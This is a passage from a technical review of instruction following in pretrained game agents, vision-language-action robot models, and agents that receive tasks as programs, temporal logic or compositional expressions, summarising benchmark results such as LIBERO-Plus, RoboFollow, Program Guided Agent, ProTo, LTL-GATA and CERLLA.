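Pretrained agents start from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents such an agent for three-dimensional video games. The agent is a Gemini model trained further, mostly on recordings of human gameplay paired with text instructions. It receives screen images and outputs keyboard and mouse commands.

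The first SIMA learned to follow hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", but was often unreliable on new ones. According to the SIMA Team, SIMA 2 can pursue high-level goals, follow instructions that combine words with images, and come much closer to human performance. The team also reports that it generalizes robustly to games it was not trained on. They measured this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and on 50 tasks in Minecraft.

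These tests move the agent to a different game, so they don't isolate the effect of a new sentence. Gemini had knowledge of Minecraft from pretraining, and the team wanted to see how far SIMA 2 could use it. ASKA, which came out in early access in June 2024, is a stricter test. Even there, success could come from familiar game skills, such as gathering resources and using menus, as well as from knowledge of words.

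Vision-language-action models bring the same approach to robots. Each builds on a pretrained vision-language model and maps camera images and a sentence to movements. Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove, where leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks reuse the instructions, objects and goals from training, with only slight changes in where the objects start. High scores are therefore almost no evidence that a model can carry out new sentences.

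### Rewording the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, used a language model to rewrite LIBERO's instructions without changing the tasks. For "push the plate to the front of the stove", one rewrite added an irrelevant detail about turning on the burner, another called the plate "the flat surface used for holding food", and a third was an instruction to make sure that the plate ended up at the front of the stove.

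Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of ten models by an average of 25 percentage points. OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, and Physical Intelligence's π₀ fell from 94.2% to 61.0%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell much less, from 97.1% to 81.5%. Of the seven kinds of change that Fei and colleagues tried, only new background textures lowered success less than rewording did on average. Changing the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position lowered it far more.

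Further training on varied examples, including new rewordings, raised one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 81.0% to 85.8% on the reworded tasks in the final benchmark. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the newer ABot-M0 with the Qwen3.5-4B language model reached 83.9% on the same category without such training. The 83.9% figure comes from one attempt at each variant, so it doesn't show how reliably the model follows any particular wording.

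Models also tolerated paraphrase in other tests. GR00T-N1.7, a recent robot model from Nvidia, succeeded in 61% to 62% of runs at all three levels of paraphrasing in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026). With typing errors, its success fell from 61% at the mildest level to 42.5% at the most severe. The instructions must therefore have influenced its actions, because typing errors would not have lowered its success if it had ignored the text.

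A model may perform equally well when an instruction is reworded because it represents both sentences as having the same meaning, or because its actions depend so little on either sentence that the difference doesn't matter. Paraphrase tests cannot distinguish these explanations, because the correct action is the same for both sentences.

### Removing or changing the instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation first by removing the instruction from ordinary LIBERO tasks, and then by keeping LIBERO's scenes but asking for a different task that the robot could do there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. The table gives success rates in percent. Its last two columns show how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the training task instead.

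| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction, new task done | New instruction, old task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT, which had handled reworded instructions well, almost never carried out a new one. When Fei and colleagues replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success also fell nearly to zero, and the robots often kept reaching for the soup. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models seemed robust to rewording because they ignored the instruction.

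A robot could also fail because it had never practised the new movement. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from some of the scenes and kept the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the robots were capable of many of these movements but went for the familiar object instead when it was present. The models also struggled with objects absent from their robot training. π₀.₅ touched the right object in 21% of runs and completed the task in 7%.

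In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they removed the object it was supposed to pick up, it closed its gripper on empty air. They describe the models as severely sensitive to paraphrase in one passage and as apparently stable in another. The problem also appears on another benchmark, RoboCasa. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions had a 44.6% success rate on 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

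A model that responds to words may not have learned their meaning. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests with new arrangements of coloured objects. In one case, the word "red" triggered a downward movement that the model had learned in training, regardless of where the red object was. In another, the robot took the object at the top although the instruction named a colour.

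### Why a model learns to ignore the sentence

The likely cause is that the training data make the sentence redundant. *APT* (2026) expresses this with quantities from information theory. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known, and I(a; ℓ | v) measures how much the instruction adds to a prediction of the action. They satisfy

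0 ≤ I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε,

where the last step assumes that ε is a small number. This holds when each training scene nearly always comes with the same instruction. If a kitchen with a coffee machine always came with "bring coffee to the office", for example, the image alone would give away the task.

The best model without access to the instruction therefore has a training error at most ε higher than the best model with it. According to *APT*, training tends to settle on the simpler solution, which uses only the image. This claim rests on how neural networks usually learn, not on the inequality. A similar tendency may explain why the text-game agent rarely opened its cookbook.

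LIBERO fits this account. In three of its four groups of tasks, the scene gives strong clues about the goal. In the "Goal" group, the scene stays the same and the tasks differ mainly in their instructions. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 10% in the "Goal" group but stayed between 83% and 98% in the others. The results of Fei and colleagues agree only in part. They also found little change in the "Object" group, but they saw a large drop only in the group of long tasks.

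Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed training scenes that allow many different tasks. Once the scene is known, the average entropy of the task is 3.78 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks. In LIBERO it is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two. A robot cannot do well in RoboFollow's scenes without the sentence. By their measure, π₀.₅ chose the right action 12% of the time with an empty instruction and 56% of the time with a real one.

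### Attempts to strengthen the instruction

Fang and colleagues tried to increase the influence of the sentence without retraining the robot model. Their method computes one action from the image and the sentence and another from the image alone, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω(a_both − a_image).

When ω is 1, the action is unchanged. A larger ω moves it further in the direction suggested by the sentence. On new instructions in familiar scenes, this raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separately trained model for the image-only action raised it to 21.7%. Fang and colleagues also report gains on real robots. In simulation, though, the improved model still completed the old task 36.2% of the time, more often than it completed the new one.

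Guo, Xie and colleagues tested a similar form of guidance on their own scenes. They also tried stronger language models, additional training on question answering, and the method from *LangForce*. None of these closed the gap between familiar and new tasks. They note that π₀.₇'s developers report that this successor to π₀.₅ follows instructions better because of more varied data and richer context. π₀.₇ was not among the nine models they tested, so they could not check this claim.

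### What pretraining changes

Pretraining clearly helps with vocabulary. A model trained on large amounts of text can connect "the flat surface used for holding food" with a plate, while an agent trained only on BabyAI's few dozen words cannot. Pretraining probably helps with paraphrase too, although by less than the LIBERO results suggest, because agents can often infer the task from the scene. There is no evidence that it helps as much with negation, order or long combinations.

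RoboFollow comes closest to testing these. One of its four task groups contains short instructions that put two actions in order, rule something out, or make the right action depend on a condition the robot can see. The table gives scores for π₀.₅, which had the highest average of the nine models. The score measures whether the robot attempts the right action at each stage, even if it handles the object clumsily.

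| Instructions about | Familiar task | New layout | New instruction | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Colour, size, shape and action | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Routes and orientations | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |

Pretrained agents still did not reliably follow instructions involving order, negation and conditions. In familiar layouts, they did just as badly on new combinations of colour, shape and action. When the layout also changed, the logical instructions had the lowest score in the table. These scores combine order, negation and conditions, so it is unclear which of the three was hardest.

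There is less evidence on longer combinations. Zhou and colleagues gave a robot model two instructions it could already follow, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on. When they joined the two into one sentence, the model consistently failed. This is a single example, but users would expect such a combination to work. By contrast, small BabyAI agents with no pretraining handled new door orders almost perfectly, though their world was much simpler and the word "after" may have helped them.

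The robot results may also understate what the pretrained models can do. Developers fine-tune these models on small sets of demonstrations (only 3,750 episodes in RoboFollow), which can weaken the models' original abilities. The SIMA Team found it crucial to mix Gemini's original kinds of training data with the gameplay data to preserve its image understanding and reasoning. Guo, Xie and colleagues tried something similar by adding question answering to the robot's training, but the robot still did far worse on new instructions than on familiar ones.

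## What happens when the same tasks are given as programs and as sentences?

In *Program Guided Agent*, Sun and colleagues gave small neural networks the same tasks as programs and as sentences. The networks completed about as many tasks from one form as from the other. Success rose sharply only when an interpreter ran the program and gave the agent one subtask at a time. This experiment is the closest to a matched comparison of the two forms, although the agents also differed in other ways.

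### The tasks and their two forms

The agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid with walls along the edge. The grid contains wood, iron, gold, a few merchants and sometimes a river, which the agent can cross only by bridge. The agent can also mine a resource, place one on the ground, build a bridge from a piece of wood, or sell something to a merchant.

The programming language has commands for these activities, conditions about the map and the agent's possessions, and the usual "if", "else", "while" and "loop". A short program might read:

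```
def run():
    if is_there[River]:
        build_bridge()
    loop(2):
        mine(Iron)
    if agent[Iron] > 1:
        place(Iron, 3, 5)
```

In English, this could be "build a bridge if there is a river, mine iron twice, and if you then have more than one piece, put one at (3, 5)".

Sun and colleagues generated 4,000 training programs and 500 test programs at random from the language's grammar. They also generated 500 harder programs with more branches and an average of 65 symbols, compared with 32 in training. Annotators studied the programming language and some sample translations, then translated all 5,000 programs into English. The researchers encouraged them to vary their wording and avoid translating line by line. The translations averaged 28 words for the ordinary test programs and 61 for the harder ones.

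These sentences vary more than BabyAI's generated English, but they all describe tasks that were first written as programs. People rarely make requests full of nested conditions and coordinates, so these tasks suit programs better than everyday requests would.

### Separating the notation from the interpreter

Five of the agents were end-to-end, so a neural network had to process the whole instruction. Two used an LSTM, and two used a Transformer, which relates each symbol or word to all the others. The fifth used a Tree-RNN, which combines the lines of a program according to how they are nested and so cannot read ordinary sentences. All five had a memory that could help them track what they had done.

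Two more agents used the interpreter. The simpler one appended the current subtask to its internal representation of the map. The full version used the subtask to rescale that representation, strengthening features relevant to the subtask and weakening others. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Instruction | How the agent processes it | Ordinary tests | Harder tests |
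|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | LSTM | 54.9 | 32.4 |
| Sentence | Transformer | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Program | LSTM | 56.7 | 38.8 |
| Program | Transformer | 49.4 | 40.9 |
| Program | Tree-RNN | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| Program | Interpreter, simpler policy | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Program | Interpreter, full policy | 94.0 | 91.8 |

Switching from sentences to programs raised the LSTM's completion rate by 1.8 points on the ordinary tests and 6.4 on the harder ones. It lowered the Transformer's rate by 3.1 points on the ordinary tests but raised it by 2.7 on the harder ones. The largest of these differences is only a little bigger than the 4.9-point standard deviation of the LSTM's score on harder sentences.

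The interpreter made a far larger difference. On the harder tests, the full version's completion rate was 49.6 points higher than that of the Tree-RNN, the best end-to-end agent. Part of this gain came from the policy's design. With the simpler policy, the gain was 43.0 points, which is a safer estimate of the interpreter's own contribution.

Agents that read programs lost a smaller share of their success on the harder tests than agents that read sentences, so Sun and colleagues suggest that explicit structure may help networks with more complex instructions. The Transformer lost 17% of its success with programs and 27% with sentences, partly because it started from a lower score with programs.

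The drop is also less informative than it seems, because the harder programs were about twice as long. If completing one is roughly like completing two ordinary programs in a row, an LSTM that completed 54.9% of ordinary sentences would complete 0.549², or about 30%, of the harder ones. It completed 32.4%, and every other agent also exceeded the rate calculated this way. The end-to-end agents' main weakness was already present on the ordinary tests, where they failed about half the time.

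### How the interpreter runs a program

The interpreter first turns the program into a tree. Each line becomes a node, and the lines indented under an "if" or a loop become its children. The interpreter then works through the tree from the top. When it reaches a condition, it sends a query to a perception module, a neural network that answers true or false from the current state of the map and the agent's possessions. When it reaches a subtask, it passes the subtask to the policy. On a map with a river, the program above would run like this:

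| Current line | Module that receives it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `is_there[River]` | Perception | True, so the interpreter enters the branch |
| `build_bridge()` | Policy | The agent builds a bridge |
| `mine(Iron)` | Policy | The agent mines one piece |
| `mine(Iron)` | Policy | The agent mines another |
| `agent[Iron] > 1` | Perception | True, so the interpreter enters the branch |
| `place(Iron, 3, 5)` | Policy | The agent puts iron at (3, 5) |

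The policy receives each subtask as ten numbers. Five identify the activity, three identify the resource, and two give the coordinates. For example, `place(Iron, 3, 5)` becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 5). The policy receives the same numbers whether this line is the whole program or part of a longer one. A longer program therefore gives the policy more subtasks, and more chances to fail, but no unfamiliar kind of instruction.

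An end-to-end agent also has to do the interpreter's work. It must work out which condition applies, choose the right branch, count the repetitions of a loop and remember which lines it has finished. Progression does some of this work for LTL formulas.

The interpreter also makes learning easier. All the agents received a reward of 1 only when they completed the whole instruction, so those with an interpreter got no extra reward for finishing a subtask. But they could first succeed at short programs and then reuse what they had learned, because they always received the same subtask as the same ten numbers. An end-to-end network has to learn that `mine(Iron)` means the same thing in the second line of one program and the ninth line of another.

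Failures were also easier to locate with the interpreter. When the agent failed a harder program, Sun and colleagues could identify the subtask where it first went wrong. The agent most often failed at moving to a location and placing an object, especially near the edge of the map. A user who knew this could check a new program for risky lines before running it. For the end-to-end agents, the analysis found broader trends, such as lower completion rates for instructions with more lines, loops and subtasks.

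### Other differences between the agents

Sun and colleagues trained the perception module separately, on correct answers to the conditions in the training programs. To compensate for this apparent unfair advantage for the agents with an interpreter, they gave the end-to-end agents the correct answers to all possible conditions at every step, even during testing. The agents with an interpreter had to rely on the module's predictions during testing. However, they received only the answer they needed, while the end-to-end agents had to learn which answers mattered.

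The interpreter also had exact information about progress. *ProTo* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a later study that used the same world, lists the hand-written rules that determine when each subtask is finished. For example, `mine(Gold)` ends when the agent has mined a piece of gold. The end-to-end agents had to infer this from their observations and memory. The 43-point gain therefore includes the value of these checks, and no agent in the experiment received them without the interpreter.

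Some of the English instructions were ambiguous. One annotator wrote "Place an iron on (7,2) and repeat 4 times", followed by a condition and a sale, so the repetition could apply to placing the iron or to what comes next. In another published example, the annotator seems to have made a mistake, because the English tells the agent to mine iron where the program has gold. Such problems limit what any agent could achieve with the sentences, but they cannot explain most of the interpreter's advantage, because the end-to-end agents that read unambiguous programs still completed at most 42.2% of the harder tasks.

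The networks were also very small by current standards, with about 0.5 to 2.6 million parameters. The sentence-reading agents started with word vectors learned from ordinary text, while the program-reading agents learned the meaning of every symbol from scratch. This gave the sentence-reading agents a slight advantage, but a much smaller one than the pretraining of a modern language model would have given them.

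No agent in the experiment combines sentences with an interpreter, because this interpreter can run only programs. Formal notation therefore mattered mostly because it made an interpreter possible. The results do not show how well an agent would do if a person or another system broke an ordinary sentence into steps and gave the agent one step at a time.

### A network that learns part of the interpreter's work

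Zhao and colleagues' system, ProTo, is a step towards a network that learns to run programs by itself, which would make the hand-written interpreter less important. It replaces the separate perception module and policy with a single Transformer that both checks conditions and chooses actions. They compared it with Program Guided Agent and an ordinary end-to-end Transformer, training each agent ten times. Programs counted as "longer" if they had more than 80 symbols and as "complex" if they contained more than four "if" or "while" commands.

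| Percentage completed | Ordinary programs | Longer programs | Complex programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end Transformer | 50.1 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| Program Guided Agent | 94.2 | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| ProTo | 97.3 | 91.2 | 95.0 |

ProTo did better than Program Guided Agent. It learned how to carry out each line, but hand-written rules still decided which line came next by moving a pointer through the program. After an "if", the pointer went to the first line of the branch that matched the network's answer. At the end of a loop, it returned to the loop's condition, and in other cases it moved to the following line. ProTo also used the same completion checks as Program Guided Agent.

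ProTo therefore does little to weaken the case for the interpreter, but it helps show which part of the interpreter matters. Program Guided Agent's policy received only the current subtask, so its success might have depended on not seeing the rest of the program. ProTo's network had access to every line and still did well, so marking the current line may be more important than hiding the others.

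Zhao and colleagues attribute ProTo's large lead over the ordinary Transformer to its explicit use of the program's structure. Besides the pointer, ProTo has a mask that controls which earlier results can influence the current line. The researchers tested ProTo without the mask only on a separate task, answering questions about images, where accuracy fell from 64.5% to 55.2%. The programs in that task had no loops or branches, so the drop does not measure how much the mask contributed in the Minecraft-like world.

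When ProTo and Program Guided Agent were also trained on examples of correct execution, their scores on ordinary programs rose to 99.1% and 96.9%. The paper does not report the same training for the end-to-end Transformer, which might have benefited more because it had the most to learn from a reward that came only at the end.

### A planner and a robot model on Towers of Hanoi

A recent comparison on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows an even wider gap in favour of a formal method, but many more things changed besides the instruction. In *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to move a tower of coloured blocks from the leftmost of three platforms to the rightmost without ever placing a larger block on a smaller one.

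The formal system used a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The researchers compared it with two fine-tuned versions of π₀, the vision-language-action model. One received the same command throughout, "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received a correct plan as a series of sentences, such as an instruction to pick up the blue block, and got each sentence only after completing the one before.

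| | Planner-based system | π₀ with one command | π₀ with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Formal start and goal states | One fixed sentence | One sentence per step |
| Order of moves | Computed by the planner | Left to the network | Supplied from outside |
| Training examples | 50 stacking demonstrations, with human labels | 300 episodes of the puzzle | 300 episodes of the puzzle |
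| Locating blocks | Separate object detector | Same network as movement | Same network as movement |
| Movement | Separate policies for different skills | One network | One network |
| Single move, success | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, success | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, success | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The planner-based system had learned the puzzle's rules from labelled stacking demonstrations, none of which showed a complete game. π₀ had been trained on complete games with three blocks. But the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" did not include the rules, so this version of π₀ had to infer them from the robot's movements. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could follow a sentence that described the whole task.

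Much of the gap with three blocks could come from differences in physical skill. The puzzle takes at least seven moves with three blocks. If each move succeeded independently at the rate measured for single moves, the planner-based system would finish 93% of games (0.99⁷), π₀ with one command would finish 38% (0.87⁷), and π₀ with a plan would finish about 3%. The actual results were close to this, at 95%, 34% and 0%. Real failures were not independent, since π₀ often failed early and usually finished once it got past the first few steps. Even so, small differences in reliability per move can produce a gap of this size without any difference in how the systems understand instructions.

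Four blocks require 15 moves. By the same calculation, π₀ should succeed 12% of the time with one command, but it completed none of 50 games. Duggan and colleagues observed that it seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks. This failure does concern generalization, although the command gave no hint that the solution had changed.

Of these experiments, the version with a plan comes closest to a sentence-reading agent with an interpreter, because something outside the network kept track of progress and supplied one short instruction at a time. Yet the robot never finished a game. Breaking a task into steps helps only if the agent follows each step and can physically complete it. Duggan and colleagues attribute π₀'s failures mainly to errors in carrying out movements. With four blocks, however, the robot also tended to move the first block towards the right platform when the instruction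 was to move it to the middle one. Other vision-language-action models have likewise repeated familiar movements when given new sentences.

The training setup may also have disadvantaged π₀. By default, the official fine-tuning software converted the movement data in a way meant for a different data format, and the researchers left this setting on. They report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern of results.

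*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider set of comparisons between robot programs and end-to-end policies. In these studies, programs do better when the structure of a task changes, and in several long or constrained tasks. But the systems that use programs often include extensive supporting software. One of them, ASPIRE, writes its own robot programs. Its average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 14% to 62% when its developers added a library of reusable skills and an engine that records each step and tests repairs. ASPIRE already wrote programs before these additions, so the notation cannot account for the improvement.

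### Logic and sentences with a pretrained model

In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pretrained model benefits from formal instructions. They trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, to control simulated robots from demonstrations. Some versions received sentences, while others received a temporal logic formula as a graph, which a separate network encoded before combining it with the camera images.

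In CALVIN, a benchmark of everyday tasks at a simulated table, the robot must complete five subtasks in a row. The testing software supplies one subtask at a time and moves on when the robot succeeds, so the robot gets the same outside help tracking its progress whether the instructions are programs or sentences. The results table shows how often the robot completed all five subtasks.

| Preparation before task training | Sentences | Logic |
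|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 48.6% | 30.8% |
| Pretraining on robot data | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| Robot pretraining designed for logic | Not tested | 62.3% |

With the original model, success was 17.8 points lower when tasks were given as logic rather than as sentences. Qwen had already learned a lot of English but was unfamiliar with the graphs, which probably explains most of the loss. After pretraining on robot data, the difference almost disappeared. The highest score came from additional training that connected the graphs to the meanings of matching sentences and preserved information about their structure. An agent that reads sentences might also have improved with equally specialized training.

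Another test used a robot arm that had to reach goals in various orders while avoiding obstacles. This time the policy received the whole formula or sentence, with no interpreter to divide it up. None of the 128 test formulas appeared in training. For each task, Liu and colleagues generated up to 256 attempts and measured how often at least one succeeded.

| Instruction and model | First attempt | Any of 256 attempts | Ordered goals, any of 256 |
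|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, original Qwen | 4.2% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Logic, original Qwen | 14.8% | 48.4% | 76.9% |
| Logic, specialized pretraining | 18.8% | 59.6% | 87.2% |

Without an interpreter, logic gave the original model an advantage of about 11 points here, which is larger than the advantage programs gave the small networks in the Minecraft-like world. But the agents that read logic also had a network designed for graphs, so Liu and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of complete systems. They trained each system only once and tested it only in simulation.

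The formulas could also contain information that the sentences left out. In one test on LIBERO-Mem, a set of tasks with several stages, the robot had to rotate three bowls through an empty plate in a fixed order. It never succeeded when given sentences, but it succeeded in 55% of runs when given formulas after specialized pretraining. The formula specified the order of the moves, while the sentence could leave some of it implicit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language can express the same requirements, so a longer sentence listing every move might have narrowed the gap.

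## Does it help to translate a sentence into a formal task before acting?

In three studies, agents succeeded more often when a separate component translated the task from ordinary words before they acted than when they read the sentences directly. One system translates the words into temporal logic, another into expressions made from "and", "or" and "not", and the third into a code that a neural network develops during training. The gain seems to come mainly from other things that translation makes possible, such as an up-to-date record of what remains to be done, and little from the formal notation itself.

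Translation also adds a step that can fail. If the agent succeeds only when the translation is right, then

P(success) = P(correct translation) × P(success given a correct translation).

An agent with perfect skills would still fail on every sentence it mistranslated. Translation therefore helps only if making tasks easier to carry out prevents more failures than mistranslation causes.

### A recipe that shrinks as the agent cooks

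Tuli and colleagues tested whether GATA, the text-game agent that rarely opened its cookbook, ignored its recipes only because it never saw them. They forced it to read the cookbook on its first move, after which it could store facts such as "apple needs cut" in the graph it uses as memory. Its performance still did not improve, so access to the instruction was not enough.

They then built LTL-GATA, which has the same kind of memory but also receives a formula. A hand-written translator extracts the goals from the game's text. The first formula is X(cookbook examined), which requires the agent to read the cookbook on its next move. Once the agent has done so, the translator writes a second formula for the recipe. If the recipe says to chop and fry a red potato, the formula is

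F(has potato) ∧ F(potato chopped) ∧ F(potato fried) ∧ F(has meal) ∧ F(meal eaten).

The formula sets no order, because the game already enforces order where it matters. It also leaves out some necessary steps, such as picking up a knife, which the agent has to learn for itself. GATA's memory serves as the event detector. When the memory records that the agent has the potato, progression removes the first part of the formula, and it removes each remaining part in the same way. Unlike most studies of formula-trained agents, this one relies on a detector that a network learned from text.

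Tuli and colleagues trained the agents on 20 or 100 games and tested them on 20 new ones at each level of difficulty. An agent earns points for each part of a recipe, so it can score well without finishing a meal. At the level where ingredients need both cutting and cooking, GATA's success rate was only about 60% as high as the share of available points it earned. LTL-GATA earned more points, and its success rate was about 82% as high as its share. Tuli and colleagues had also fixed two errors in GATA's original code, which improved it considerably, so they compared LTL-GATA with a stronger GATA than the published version.

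LTL-GATA's lead was smaller in games with several rooms. In those games it received an extra formula for the task of reaching the kitchen, but the formula did not include a route, and both agents often failed to find the way there.

### Which part of the cooking agent helped?

Tuli and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. When they turned off progression, LTL-GATA performed worse than the agents with no formula, because the formula still required the agent to fry a potato it had already fried. This suggests that giving an agent an outdated instruction can be worse than giving it none.

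Unlike GATA, LTL-GATA also received an extra reward of 1 for completing a formula and lost 1 for breaking one, which ended the game early. These incentives mattered mostly at the start, because the game itself gives no points for reading the cookbook, and any other opening move violates the first formula.

Either incentive alone was enough to keep LTL-GATA working. When Tuli and colleagues removed both, the agent stopped opening the cookbook, never received the recipe formula and did about as well as GATA. The other changes to the network, such as its separate encoders for different kinds of text, were still in place, so they are unlikely to explain LTL-GATA's gain.

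In the version with early endings but no extra reward, the early endings could affect only the opening moves, because a recipe formula made only of "eventually" parts can never become false. After those moves, this agent differed from the GATA agent that had to read the cookbook mainly in having a separate, regularly updated statement of what was left to do. Both had read the recipe and neither earned a bonus for finishing it, but only the agent with the statement benefited.

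This statement probably did not have to be in logic. The network received it as a string of words, such as "eventually player has pepper and eventually pepper is cut", and processed it with the same kind of text encoder it used for the game's descriptions. Performance was almost the same whether each proposition was a single token or several ordinary words. An English list with finished items crossed out might have worked equally well, but Tuli and colleagues did not test one. LTL did supply an exact rule for crossing items out. The translator could probably have been more general too, since a large version of GPT-3 wrote most of the formulas correctly from six examples.

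### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) present CERLLA, an agent that uses the formal expression to determine how to combine skills it has already learned, rather than feeding the expression into a network.

CERLLA acts in a version of BabyAI where it must pick up a suitable object in a room of five. The objects are keys, balls and boxes in six colours, which gives 18 kinds. Some tasks specify a single attribute, such as "pick up an object that is not yellow". Others combine a colour and a shape, such as "pick up a yellow object that is not a box". Each of the six colours and three shapes can be wanted or unwanted, which gives 18 single-attribute tasks. Each of the 18 pairs of colour and shape appears in eight more tasks, for a total of 162.

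Each skill is a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from an action. CERLLA's value functions also depend on which object the agent is heading for. Q(s, g, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s with object g as the goal. A penalty for picking up any other object keeps the values of different goals apart. The skills can then be combined with simple arithmetic:

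- Q for "A or B" is max(Q_A, Q_B)
- Q for "A and B" is min(Q_A, Q_B)
- Q for "not A" is (Q_MAX + Q_MIN) − Q_A

Q_MAX holds the values for a task in which every object earns the full reward, and Q_MIN holds the values for a task in which none does.

Suppose an agent is told to "pick up a red object that is not a ball", and three objects are each five steps away. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and picking up a correct object adds 2. Going to an object then yields a total of 1.5 if it counts as correct and −0.5 if it does not.

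| Object | Red | Ball | Not ball | Red and not ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red key | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Red ball | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue key | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The "not ball" column is 1 minus the "ball" column, because 1.5 + (−0.5) = 1. The last column is the smaller of "red" and "not ball". Only the red key has a high value there, so the agent goes to it, even if it has never practised this combination.

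The calculation would not work reliably with ordinary value functions, which give one number per action and do not distinguish between goals. Suppose there is a red key and a blue ball on the left, and a red ball further away on the right. Moving left is a good way to reach something red and a good way to reach a ball, so the minimum of those two values would send the agent left, where there is no red ball.

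### How CERLLA learns to translate

The agent first pretrains for 19 million steps without any instructions. It uses one million steps to learn Q_MIN and 18 million to learn Q_MAX, one million for each kind of object. The nine basic skills then need no further training. For example, for the skill "red", software takes the values of red objects from Q_MAX and those of all other objects from Q_MIN. Each skill succeeds about 98% of the time.

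A language model then writes the expressions. Cohen and colleagues labelled the skills only Symbol_0 to Symbol_8 and did not tell the model what they do. For each instruction, the model proposes ten expressions, and the agent tries each in 100 episodes. If an expression succeeds at least 92% of the time, the system stores it with the instruction as an example. If two expressions work for the same instruction, the system keeps the shorter one. For later instructions, a keyword search selects up to ten stored examples to show the model.

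With GPT-4 as the translator, CERLLA reached 92% success on the 162 tasks after about 600,000 further steps. An agent that received the correct expression for every task also reached 92%, so relying on GPT-4's translations did not measurably reduce success. The remaining failures came from imperfect skills and chance. End-to-end agents based on the original BabyAI design, including one that used sentence vectors from a pretrained language model, reached only about 80% after 21 million steps.

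In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues split the tasks at random into 81 for training and 81 for testing. CERLLA did about equally well on both halves after a million steps of task training. The end-to-end agent still did clearly worse on the test half after 21 million steps.

Cohen and colleagues think the comparison puts CERLLA at a disadvantage, because they counted its pretraining steps even though those steps involved no language. The end-to-end agent practised the actual instructions throughout. But the pretraining also taught CERLLA exactly the parts that make up the tasks. It practised reaching all 18 kinds of object, and the researchers specified which objects had which attribute. The test tasks therefore contained new combinations but no new objects.

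The end-to-end agent had no such preparation and never received the expressions as input, so the experiment did not test whether they would have helped it. Sun and colleagues found only a small difference between programs and sentences for their end-to-end agents, which suggests that expressions might not have helped much.

### Why GPT-3.5 was not good enough

With GPT-3.5 as the translator, CERLLA did no better than the end-to-end agents, even after two million steps of task training. It had the same skills and eventually found working expressions for most of the tasks, but these expressions made poor examples for the next instruction.

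For "pick up an object that is not grey", it stored the equivalent of "(a ball and Symbol_1) or not grey". This is correct, because the part in brackets can never add a grey object. But a model given it as an example may associate "not grey" with balls. Cohen and colleagues describe many of the stored expressions as inconsistent or needlessly complicated. Making the model's guesses less random produced better expressions but slowed the search for them.

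Testing by success can also let through expressions that are wrong. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021) faced this problem with an earlier version of the system, which they tested on 18 tasks, such as "pick up the red ball", in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*. The translator could learn to use only the colour or only the shape. Suppose it translates "red ball" as "red" and the room contains one other object, chosen at random. That object is a red key or a red box 2 times in 18, and the agent might then choose wrongly half the time. The faulty expression would succeed in about 94% of episodes, just short of the 95% that counted as solving a task. To discourage such shortcuts, the researchers made the penalty for failure twice the reward for success.

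With four random objects in the room, as in the later study, the same expression would succeed only about 80% of the time and usually fail the 92% test, so a varied environment helps ensure that a translation has the right meaning.

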